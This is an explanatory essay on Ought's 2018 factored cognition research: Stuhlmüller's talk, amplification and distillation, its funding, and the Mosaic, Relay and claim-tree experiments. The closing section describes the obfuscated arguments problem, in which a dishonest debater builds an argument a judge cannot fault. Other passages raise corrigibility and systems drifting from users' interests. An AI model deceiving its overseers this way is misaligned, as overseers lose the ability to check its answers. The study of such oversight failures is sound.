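# Andreas Stuhlmüller's 2018 account of Ought's factored cognition research, and how its expectations fared

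## Ought in 2018 and the record of what Stuhlmüller said

Factored cognition is the research question of whether, and how, people can split complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces, so that whoever works on one piece needs to know very little about the rest. The question matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because some plans for supervising very capable systems work only if thinking can be split this way, at least for the tasks that matter. Ought, a small non-profit in San Francisco, made the question its main project in 2018. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained the reasoning behind the project in a talk that spring, and Ought published the transcript.

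Stuhlmüller came to the subject from cognitive science. He did his PhD at MIT with Josh Tenenbaum and then worked at Stanford with Noah Goodman, according to the autobiographical note in the Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*. There he studied the mind and probabilistic programming, which means writing models of uncertain reasoning as computer programs. He now runs Elicit, the AI research assistant that Ought later turned to.

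In the talk, Stuhlmüller gave Ought's mission as "finding scalable ways to leverage ML for deliberation" (ML is machine learning). Ought explained in the December edition of its *Progress update* (2018) that a method is scalable if better ML or more computing power makes it more helpful without people having to supply more data. He usually meant "scalable" to include "aligned" as well, so a method that grew more powerful while drifting away from its users' interests would not count.

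"Deliberation" covers questions that have no quick test for a right answer. *Our Mission*, Ought's undated statement of purpose, gives examples such as why some countries prosper while others fail and what a person should do with their life. Ought worried that ML would not help with such questions, because ML does best with a well-defined task, plenty of data and a clear objective. In Go, the task is to choose a move, the data are recorded games, and the objective is to win. Thinking about one's career has none of these in any obvious form.

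In his talk, Stuhlmüller proposed a substitute for each. The task would be answering questions, the data would be records of people reasoning in small explicit steps, and the objective would be to take the steps people would endorse after thinking them over. He wanted reasoning that people would endorse rather than a faithful copy of how they normally reason, since making each step explicit changes how people think anyway.

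The team was small. Stuhlmüller credited the project to Ozzie Gooen, Ben Rachbach, Andrew Schreiber and Ben Weinstein-Raun, and to two board members, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans. Christiano had proposed the training method that motivated the project, and Evans was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to the July edition of Ought's *Progress update* (2018), Gooen and Schreiber built a web app for splitting up questions, Weinstein-Raun built a command-line counterpart, and Rachbach ran operations on an interim basis. The three developers were contractors. By then Ought had considered 117 potential hires but had not filled any of its advertised full-time roles. A research engineer, Derek Elkins, joined in November, and two more developers, Zak Miller and Ben Goldhaber, worked on the experiments in the second half of the year.

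### External and internal supervision

Stuhlmüller began with how most researchers who openly aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can handle any intellectual task) were working in 2018. They placed a learning agent in an environment, often a simulated physical one, set it tasks, and adjusted it according to how well it did. This is external supervision, in which the trainers judge the agent's output. The agent may well learn strategies for making decisions, but nobody chooses or sees them. He thought it was not entirely wrong to describe this approach as "recapitulating evolution".

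This hardly matters for a Go program, which only has to win, but it does matter for an adviser. On Stuhlmüller's account, whether a system is aligned depends on what it is trying to do, which is a fact about its decision process. Under external supervision, nobody observes that process, and training controls it only indirectly. Two advisers could give the same good answers in every test and still have different goals. Stuhlmüller granted that tools for reading a network's internals would help people diagnose failures, but unless trainers could also use those tools during training, they might still be stuck with designs that are difficult to align.

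His alternative was internal supervision, or supervising the thinking as well as the result. The later name, which Stuhlmüller now uses, is process supervision. He cited Neural Programmer-Interpreters, networks that learn from step-by-step traces of a program running, as a notable precedent. He proposed codifying reasoning that people consider good, including both formal principles such as probability theory and rougher heuristics and sanity checks that hold only in some situations. A system built this way could do something bad only through a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed.

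Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point. A series of individually sensible steps can still lead to a foolish conclusion. The approach also appealed to him because designers would not have to decide in advance how an agent should make decisions under uncertainty or what humans ultimately value. They could build systems that share people's present uncertainty about these questions and leave them open.

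Much of the appeal of machine learning over ordinary programming is that nobody has to spell out how to solve the problem, and internal supervision loses part of that advantage. Stuhlmüller thought this explained why so few researchers were pursuing the approach. A system that learns to imitate human reasoning would also seem to stop at human level, whereas most successful automation has gone past it, sometimes by a long way. He needed to explain how such a system could eventually surpass the people it imitates.

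He also conceded that external and internal supervision are ends of a spectrum, and that practical systems would probably combine both. Ought worked near the internal end because fewer people were working on that approach.

Later in 2018 he decided he had been careless with this part of the talk. In a comment listing what he would change, he wrote that it had mixed up several ideas. One was training an agent to work in a space that people can read, taking steps an expert would approve. Another was training a network to reproduce the answers of a large team of experts, each of whom had taken one small step. He had also mixed in transparency, here meaning inspecting that network to check that it behaves as the team would.

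The correction considerably weakens the simple version of the safety argument. A network trained on the team's answers learns the team's conclusions but not the steps that led to them, because a full record of those steps would be exponentially large. The promise that humans endorse every step therefore holds only for the team. The inspection is needed because nobody has observed how the network that replaces the team makes its decisions.

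### Factored cognition, amplification and distillation

Factored cognition is the question of how much hard thinking divides, or can be made to divide, into parts that people can work on without seeing the whole problem. Suppose a family wants to know whether it would save money by moving to the next town. One person looks up rents there, another prices the season ticket into the city, and a third finds out what childcare costs. A fourth sees only those figures and the family's current spending, and does the sum. This question factors easily because nobody needs to see the whole problem. If the family wants to know whether it would be happy in the next town, it is much less clear what the pieces would be, or whether a stranger given one of them could do anything useful with it.

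Amplification means making a question-answerer more capable by letting it put sub-questions to copies of itself. One person with 15 minutes will give a poor answer about the move. The same person should give a better one if they can hand pieces of the problem to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. But this is slow and takes a lot of labour.

Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the slow team's answers, so that a single call to the model can replace running the whole team. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, alternates amplification and distillation, using copies of each distilled model as the helpers in the next round. The overseer is always a team built from the latest model, and the hope is that this team stays more capable than the model being trained. This was Stuhlmüller's answer to the worry that capability would be capped at human level.

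In the talk he divided the automation of deliberation into two steps. The first is making the thinking explicit enough to copy, which roughly matches amplification. The second is copying it, which roughly matches distillation. In 2018 Ought was working almost entirely on the first step. He said that anything beyond basic automation was out of scope for the time being, and that distillation in rich domains would need much better ML than existed in May 2018.

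Stuhlmüller's later comment also clarified the term "factored cognition". He wrote that it is a research question and not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if people could factor hard thinking, someone would still need a way to train aligned systems with it, such as the rest of iterated amplification. The answer would also interest people who aren't concerned with alignment, such as those building tools for delegating mental work. This distinction matters for judging Ought's later findings, because a good result with human teams would remove one obstacle to Christiano's scheme but leave the others, above all distillation.

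### Who paid for it

In May 2018, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 for Ought's general support, the largest recorded grant to Ought that year. *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) briefly explains why. The funder considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected, thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust his plans, and saw minor signs that Ought was well run, such as its tie to Goodman at Stanford and its place in the StartX accelerator. Open Philanthropy also wrote that Christiano was excited by the plan and that "we trust his judgement".

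That last reason is weaker as outside evidence than it looks, because Christiano's endorsement came from inside the project. He had devised the method that Ought's work was meant to inform, sat on Ought's board, and had made a grant to Ought himself. He was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. Open Philanthropy disclosed the grant and the advisory role, and some overlap was hard to avoid in a field this small.

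The money was meant to pay for a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. Open Philanthropy expected Ought to start with concepts and prototypes and to become more empirical and application-driven over time, depending on what the research showed. It did not expect many academic papers.

A second grant, worth $225,000 over two years, came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and other powerful technologies. It was part of FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, its second round of funding for AI safety. FLI's page for the grant, *Factored Cognition* (2023), lists Evans as primary investigator. Ought had applied with him, and in July it planned to spend the money on interns at FHI who wanted to collaborate.

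In their abstract, the applicants said they would find out how ML could be used for AGI in a "safely scalable" way, so that a system becomes more aligned with human interests as its ML components improve. They wrote that existing approaches arguably fail this test, because an agent can stop being aligned once its cognitive resources exceed those of the human overseeing it. They considered iterated amplification a promising alternative. ML was not yet advanced enough to test it directly, so they planned to run amplification with people in place of the AI, try different factoring schemes, and use automation to reach larger tasks. Experiments with people can show whether a team can break up a problem and solve it, but not whether a model that learns from such a team stays aligned, so even complete success would have answered only part of the applicants' question.

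In its December update, Ought also reported $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. It admitted that it had not clearly explained what it did, including to what extent it was a research lab or was aiming to build a product.

### Where his 2018 views are on record

Some accounts place Stuhlmüller's 2018 views in an interview with Lucas Perry on FLI's AI Alignment Podcast, but FLI's listings show no such episode. The FLI grant may help to explain the attribution. The series had seven numbered episodes that year, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell in April, then Kaj Sotala, Roman Yampolskiy, Brian Tomasik with David Pearce, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, and Rohin Shah in December. Shah's episode, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), is number seven, and the next, from January 2019, is number eight in FLI's podcast feed, so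 the numbering leaves no gap for a missing interview.

Shah discussed Ought with Perry in April 2019, in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Parts 1 and 2, 2019). He described Ought as testing whether people can solve arbitrarily complex tasks by decomposing them, and said he was particularly excited about this kind of work.

Stuhlmüller's own account is in the talk, versions of which he gave at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley on 25 April 2018, at a joint DeepMind–FHI seminar on 24 May and at FHI the next day. The transcript later appeared in a sequence of posts on iterated amplification on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, where he added a comment with corrections. Where the talk and the comment disagree, the comment better reflects what he thought by the end of 2018.

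The December progress update uses the first person singular in places, and the writer is evidently Stuhlmüller, since he mentions adding that comment. It is also the first of these documents written after Ought had run multi-user experiments. When he gave the talk, and still in July, Ought had tried its web app only in informal sessions with one person at a time.

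## How factored cognition was meant to work, and its link to iterated amplification

Ought's design starts from what Stuhlmüller called a workspace, a page on a screen that shows one person one question. That person can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for somebody else, who has the same three options, so a hard question becomes a tree of questions with the original at its root. Each workspace has a limited budget of work, and whoever asks a sub-question decides how much of that budget to pass on, which keeps the tree finite.

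The person in a workspace sees the question, the notes and the answers to any sub-questions, but not what anyone else is doing. They also have very little time; Stuhlmüller suggested 15 minutes. Someone who works on a problem for a week builds up a mental picture of it that no record captures. If nobody stays long enough to build one, whatever shapes a decision is written down, where a machine-learning model could learn from it.

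Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* makes two more assumptions: workers are well motivated, and they all have the same background knowledge. Its imaginary worker, H, is a helpful computer science graduate with 15 minutes to spare. Real workers would fit these assumptions less well, but imagining H let Ought treat the organisation of thinking as algorithm design. The task was to choose and combine calls to H so that together they solve a problem H can't solve alone.

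Suppose the question is 23 × 47. The first person asks for 20 × 47 and 3 × 47. Two other people, who don't need to know the original question, answer 940 and 141. The first person adds these and replies 1,081.

This example leaves open what happens to the first person's 15 minutes while they wait for answers. If the clock stops, they get extra time to think. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Stuhlmüller preferred to give the page to a new worker once the answers came back. The first worker's notes then have to include everything they had in mind.

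### Pointers, the human policy and the transition function

With plain text alone, workers couldn't include a novel in a question or return a long essay as an answer. Stuhlmüller's solution was to use pointers, which let a short message refer to a large object. A worker asked to summarise book #1, for example, can open #1 to find the first sentence and another pointer to the rest.

Pointers also let people work on data without seeing its contents. To find the length of list #1, a worker can ask whether #1 is empty. If it isn't, they ask for the length of the rest of the list after the first item and add one.

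Stuhlmüller described the whole system with two functions. The human policy takes a context, meaning a frozen snapshot of a workspace, and returns an action. The transition function takes that context and action and returns a set of new contexts:

- human policy: context → action
- transition function: (context, action) → set of new contexts

When the first person asks for 20 × 47, the transition function produces two contexts. One is the original page, now with a reference to the sub-question, and the other is a fresh page for whoever will answer it. Applying the two functions repeatedly grows the tree.

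The policy has no memory, so the same page always leads to the same action, whoever sees it. Real people differ, as Stuhlmüller acknowledged, but the simplification makes "learn to do what the workers do" a well-defined machine-learning problem. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype from 2018, relies on the same assumption. Its four commands let the user ask a sub-question, edit the scratchpad, unlock a pointer, or reply.

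### Running an algorithm and finding one

A tree of workspaces with pointers can run any algorithm, because the workers can imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical device that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation. Each worker needs to see only the current position on the tape to follow one rule and pass the result on.

Universality is less impressive than it sounds. Workers could run a chess program this way without knowing any chess, but only because somebody had already written the program. Stuhlmüller made the same point in the talk, saying that if a tree can't solve some problem, it's because people composing short tasks can't come up with the right program, not because the framework can't run it. Ought wanted to find out whether they can, and universality doesn't settle that.

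His examples moved gradually away from arithmetic. One was a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that combines bounds on its parts. One question in the taxonomy is how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. One worker reports that a dime has a volume of 0.34 cubic centimetres. If another estimates that the bath holds between 150 and 300 litres, a third can divide and reply with a range of roughly 440,000 to 880,000 dimes, without allowing for the gaps between them.

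The first worker could also ask, "What are a few different ways we could approach the task?" In Ought's version, the answer is a pointer to a list of five approaches, and the next step is to try each one. Stuhlmüller called this kind of reasoning in some ways the most important of his examples. Without it, the workers have to use whatever breakdown the first worker thinks of. With a larger budget for this question, the plan could change completely, and workers could also ask how best to look for approaches.

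Stuhlmüller later wrote in a comment that there wasn't much more of the example to see than the screenshot, and that fuller trees of this kind were on Ought's roadmap.

### From human labour to a trained model

Workers in a large tree would repeat many of the same small actions. The simplest way to reduce this repetition is to store each action with the page that prompted it, and reuse the action when the same page comes up again. Pointers let stored actions be reused much more widely, because a page that shows only "#1" looks the same whatever #1 contains. Once people have shown how to find the length of an empty list and a non-empty one, the stored actions work for lists of any length.

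Derek Elkins, Ought's research engineer, tested how much stored actions could automate. He built a prototype called Affable and used it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation using only functions. Elkins worked through two short expressions, (λx.x)(λy.y) and (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), by answering questions about what they evaluate to. Ought reported in December 2018 that this was enough to automate the evaluation of every later expression, including exponentiation and infinite loops. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored actions as code.

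So a finite amount of human work can automate an unlimited amount of computation. But Elkins was implementing a procedure for evaluating such expressions that he already knew when he started. His result strengthens the case that a tree can carry out a known algorithm, but it doesn't show whether a tree can discover a new one.

Reuse also requires an exact match, so two pages with the same question but different budgets count as different pages. One fix, which Christiano had used, was to show only budgets rounded to the nearest power of ten. A page that nobody has seen before instead requires a model that predicts what a person would do.

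Stuhlmüller didn't expect models to manage this for general questions any time soon, so they would have to abstain when they couldn't. Small error rates add up quickly. A model that picks the right action 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

Ought had already studied the prediction problem with researchers at FHI, in a project called Predicting Slow Judgments. They asked people how likely political statements and numerical estimates were to be true, giving them more time with each attempt, and then tried to predict the slow judgments mostly from quick ones. The project went badly, taking about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for what Ought called "relatively little scientific gain". Two of the researchers tried making the predictions by hand and did about as well as a simple model. Ought thought the dataset was unsuitable, so the failure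 is weak evidence about imitation in general.

Even good imitation would not make very large trees practical. If every worker asks two sub-questions, a tree that goes 20 levels below its root has 2²¹ − 1 workspaces, or about 2.1 million. A model that automates 90% of the actions would still leave people with the equivalent of about 210,000 workspaces. Each added level doubles the work, so adding a little over three levels would cancel the saving.

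To avoid this, a model has to replace whole subtrees, and in Christiano's iterated amplification, distillation trains such a model. The procedure begins with one person and two human helpers, a tree of three nodes. A model learns to give the answers this team gives. Two copies of the model then replace the helpers, and a new model learns from the new team. The tree still has three nodes, but each helper now stands in for the whole previous team. If each model reproduced its team's answers exactly, the twentieth team would give the same answers as the full tree of 2.1 million workspaces.

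In a later comment, Stuhlmüller said he had described distillation as imitation in the talk because that is easier to explain, but he thought it would probably need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score, to compete with other methods. He would also have explained why people might not need to supply an enormous amount of training data. An expert who breaks down a question is in effect writing a procedure, and software can apply that procedure to large external datasets to generate many more questions and answers. The model could also train first on a different problem, such as predicting text.

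### The 2018 test of the training loop

In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reported a test of this loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. In another, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to output where one item ends up after many shuffles. The question of where an item lands after 40 shuffles splits into two: where it lands after 20, and where an item starting from there lands after 20 more.

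A hand-written program, rather than people, broke down the questions, and one model learned to imitate that program. A second model learned to reproduce the answers of a system made up of the first model and several copies of the second. The second model answered at random to begin with, so the system could handle only questions that didn't need the copies' help. Once the second model had learned to answer those, the system could handle slightly harder ones, which the second model then learned in turn.

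The method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the hand-written program for each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results are good evidence that the loop can be stable and require little human effort when questions split cleanly into smaller ones.

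The experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. The experiments also did not test whether a model could learn the messier breakdowns that people would produce.

They argued that real tasks would probably work, mainly because a person coordinating several copies of a model only has to do better than one copy. Even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage their incentives or the politics among them.

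Ought set a harder test, which was whether people with 15 minutes each could match one person with no time limit. A team could fail that test and still be useful for training, at least for a few rounds. But the model can keep improving only if coordination still helps as the questions get harder.

### Four premises and their objections

Stuhlmüller's case for the programme comes down to four claims, although he didn't number them:

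1. Small pieces of thinking can together recover what one person achieves over a long time.
2. Larger trees can reach much higher ability than that.
3. A model can learn to answer faithfully as the tree would.
4. Building a system from steps that people endorse makes bad outcomes less likely.

Someone who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually done many easier ones and picked up concepts and hunches along the way, but no worker in the tree has done that. Stuhlmüller thought problems that depend on this kind of gradual learning looked particularly challenging, and said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to handle them. He suggested that one place to start was to turn the relevant parts of the book into explicit statements of meaning, linked by pointers, so that later workers could ask whether one statement implied another.

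Factored cognition closely resembles good old-fashioned AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. Stuhlmüller said the resemblance was deliberate and that Ought was trying to succeed where that approach had failed. Ought's main advantage was that it could use procedures that required exponential amounts of computation, because it planned to have a distilled model stand in for them rather than run them directly.

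That answer makes the first claim depend on the third, because the extra computation returns if distillation fails. Reducing computation also doesn't help anyone find the right breakdown. Stuhlmüller gave another example, in which workers judge whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on their own grasp of the language. He said that getting the breakdown right was substantially harder than doing the task.

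The most ambitious version of the claim was that short tasks could solve any problem to any level of quality. Ought thought it reasonable to expect this to be false, since it would mean that no task requires years of learning. It still considered the goal useful for finding designs that might scale part of the way.

A larger tree doesn't necessarily give a better answer, because a million people can follow a bad plan. Stuhlmüller proposed using part of the budget to choose the plan, as in the question about different approaches to the bathtub. A large tree can also go wrong even when each worker responds sensibly to the page in front of them, and nobody is in a position to notice the error.

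Ought proposed letting workers request a pointer to a record of the entire tree and ask sub-questions about it, such as where the budget went. Answering those questions also takes a tree. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* warns that "we are in trouble" if trees start to need such checks before they are large enough to carry them out.

Stuhlmüller later conceded that there was "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which broke down particular questions, like a Fermi estimate. To go far beyond what they could do alone, the people involved would in effect have to specify general algorithms for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seemed to him harder to get right. Success with dimes and bathtubs would therefore be weak evidence about the kind of breakdown that the second claim needs.

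Stuhlmüller expected some subjects to be hard to distill almost regardless of how machine learning developed. He also thought that training a model on the team's questions and answers would not be enough to copy the team faithfully. This would probably also require adversarial training, which looks for cases where a model goes wrong, and tools that let the team examine the model's internals.

The toy experiments support the claim only where a program can check the answers. Christiano and his co-authors also noted that the trained model might solve a task in a totally different way from the breakdown that produced its training data. They saw this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than solving it piece by piece. But it is a drawback for safety, because people endorsed only the breakdown.

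Besides the gap between the team and its distilled copy, Stuhlmüller left open what would happen to the team's habits after many rounds. He did not yet know whether the system would remain corrigible, meaning that it would go on accepting correction. He also did not know whether small differences in the starting instructions would lead to wildly different behaviour, or whether all careful set-ups would end up behaving much the same. He thought that keeping messages to a sentence or two would reduce one class of security vulnerabilities, but he expected the right length to be at least slightly greater than in his examples.

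Experiments with people mainly provide evidence about the first two claims. This fits his later description of factored cognition as a research question, not an alignment method by itself.

### The challenge problems

For those experiments, Stuhlmüller picked problems that seemed especially likely to defeat the method. Some were mathematics or programming puzzles of the kind that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning. These would test whether a team could solve such a puzzle if no member spent more than 15 minutes on it. Textbook exercises would test whether a tree can replace learning over time. Checking politicians' claims would test whether workers can weigh evidence explicitly, when people normally rely on judgements they find hard to put into words.

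Two other groups of tasks went beyond a single fixed question. Personal questions such as "Where should I go on vacation?" require a conversation in which each reply changes the situation. Prioritising a user's tasks would test reasoning about strategy, since the work within a tree also has to be prioritised.

A team that solved problems like these would have given Ought strong evidence for the first claim. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because the web apps Ought used with its volunteers did not yet include the stored actions and trained models that were supposed to make large trees practical, so people had to fill in every workspace themselves.

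## What the experiments with people found, 2018 to 2020

Ought's solo trials couldn't show how much harder the work gets when the person in one workspace hasn't seen the others. In July 2018 Ought planned a cheap first group test with about five people, in which a human manager would hand out the workspaces. Doing this by hand proved harder than Ought expected, so Zak Miller built an automatic scheduler, and the group sessions began that autumn.

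### Question trees in Mosaic

Mosaic was Ought's web app for building trees of questions. Over two months, Ought used it in seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace, a tenth of the time Stuhlmüller had suggested in his talk.

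A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the teams at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. This is plausible, but none of the sessions tested it.

The 90-second limit forced people to pass work on, but it also made them frantic. Ought suspected that this made the problems harder than they needed to be, and came to prefer limits on how much people could read and write, such as 400 characters per workspace. A character limit also tests factored cognition more directly, because someone who has read only 400 characters knows very little of the whole problem, however long they think about it.

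Ought also tried to save time on the routine parts of a tree. Some sub-questions can obviously be split further, and watching people do it teaches little. Ought let certain users, whom it called oracles, see all the background and take as long as they liked. The oracles answered the routine sub-questions directly and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. The drawback is that somebody has to decide beforehand which sub-questions are routine. If they get this wrong, the team may finish a tree only because an oracle answered a sub-question that couldn't be split.

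The participants also had no settled conventions, for instance on whether someone with time left in their budget should use it up or hand it back.

Stuhlmüller was hesitant to draw conclusions, but his tentative view was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He felt confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. He also thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hard core of the problem. It seems unlikely that they could have, since the programme's first premise is about work that takes one person a long time, and an SAT question takes ten minutes at most.

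### Ten-minute turns in Relay

Ben Goldhaber built a second app, Relay, without the tree, to find out how people would divide up work if nobody imposed a structure on them. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to the next player. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so it was clear whether a team had succeeded.

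By December 2018, 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 problems. They solved four of the problems. A later count lists 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with the same 40 problems and four solutions. The counts probably differ because they date from slightly different times.

Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but many of the failures may just be chains that ran out of players. Only 25 problems had at least five attempts. Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, so a typical problem received about as much work as one person would have needed, and much of that time went on reading other people's notes.

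That excuse doesn't apply to the longest chain, in which 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. One line of the code was still wrong when the last player finished. Ten minutes each wasn't enough to understand the program and also search it for mistakes. Other chains went better. Players solved one problem in three turns, each building on the previous player's work, and on another they came within 0.00000001 of the right answer after 13 attempts.

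One player compared a turn to returning to his own project after a long break. Sometimes he opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading. He made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. He could do that without understanding the puzzle, which is how factored cognition is supposed to work. But an earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that the test would be useful.

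Ought gave several reasons not to read much into the results. A good player has to resist the urge to get as far as possible, and instead leave things in order for the next person. People needed several games to learn this, and many played only a few. Skill also varied widely. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with no time limit, so when a chain of them fails, the ten-minute turns may not be the cause. A success can mislead too, because a strong player may ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

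A fair test would have given practised players similar problems to solve alone and in relay. Ought didn't run one, though it did start moving to fixed teams.

### Two readings of the 2018 results

Critics of factored cognition say the teams in Relay failed just as anyone who has worked at a company would have predicted. They argue that engineers who design something together explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a fault in one part is often a change to another. In their view, a project would collapse if its ten engineers were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

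Ought called everything it ran in 2018 "exploratory experiments". It was learning how to run such studies, and didn't intend the experiments as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Ought wrote this after the results were in, but it is consistent with Ought's earlier plan, from July, to put off extensive testing until its app could reuse stored actions.

Ought has a stronger argument about Relay than its critics do. The experiment had no comparison group and gave most problems too little time, so it can't support the conclusions critics draw from it. The critics have better evidence from ordinary working life, where people have had strong incentives to split up difficult work and still find that hard to do.

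Defenders reply that copies of one model would be free of office politics, as Christiano and his co-authors had argued. The copies would also be equally skilled, and they could all use a good way of working once one was found. This would remove several of Relay's problems. It wouldn't obviously remove the bug that remained after 41 players had worked on the program, because a copy with too little time to understand the program would have the same difficulty as a stranger.

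### Judging arguments one step at a time

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking teams to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change. Producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of sub-questions, and there was little point in piecing together work that an expert could already do. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Judgements are also more useful for training, because they can score whatever a model produces, while a demonstration shows only one way to do the task.

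In the first version, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album, after reading at most 650 characters. Two experts read the whole review and gave rival answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a deceptive one.

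The trees grew too large here as well. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments among 22 people, and still had not answered its top-level question. Ought then had the experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

In January 2020 Ought reported a more modest experiment, in which experts wrote small arguments in full before any judge saw them. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert argued for the claim in either case, and a second expert chose quotations against it.

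Each argument, or claim tree, came in three depths. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the main claim and quotations supported the subclaims. Each judge saw only one of these steps and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true, given the evidence shown.

Ought used a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree passed. To score a step, it took the value at a chosen percentile of the judges' percentages and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%.

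The main analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments across the three depths. At depth 0 the judges performed at chance. When they had to guess, they got 20 of the original 51 claims right.

At depth 2, with the best settings, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, a precision of 0.91. It rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so its recall, the share of true claims it accepted, was 0.42. Overall it judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

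Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 0.8. Depth 2 did worse with other settings:

| Percentile used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment on a step, so the top two rows give almost every judge a veto. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, and one very sceptical judge could reject it. This worked because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average judgment was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

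Depth 1, with its own best settings, reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths really differed, and some of the depth-2 judges had more text to work from. The claims also favoured depth 2, because Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote them with depth-2 trees in mind. For factored cognition, the uncertainty about depth matters more than the headline figures, because the hope is that deeper trees do better.

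One false claim that got through was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who sees only those lines will reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one is a college graduate. But such clues were scattered through the text, and the second expert could answer only with 200 characters of quotation and had no room to explain. Ought proposed letting that expert make claims too, which would probably have fixed this case.

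More often, the judges failed to notice that part of a claim had no support. This happened in eight of the nine false positives that Ought examined.

Under the weakest-link rule, sound arguments are less likely to pass the longer they are. For example, if each sound step passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sound four-step argument passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and a sound 20-step argument 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). For the 20-step argument to pass 90% of the time, each step would have to pass about 99.5% of the time.

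Ought had already suggested voting as a remedy. If five judges vote on each step, and their mistakes are also independent, the 20-step argument passes 84% of the time. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share, and five people who read about "rich kids" will probably all picture teenagers.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Ought's judges checked every step of every tree. Nobody can check millions of steps, so larger schemes need someone to direct the judge to any faulty step. In debate, a proposal closely related to iterated amplification, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people played both the debaters and the judges in 2020, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that the opponent knew was wrong but couldn't fault at any particular step. They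 called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test proves that these factors exist. A dishonest debater who denies this picks a number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but if an opponent could always tell which one, they could factor the number. The debater can keep splitting the claims this way until almost every piece is true, so a judge who checks a few will find nothing wrong.

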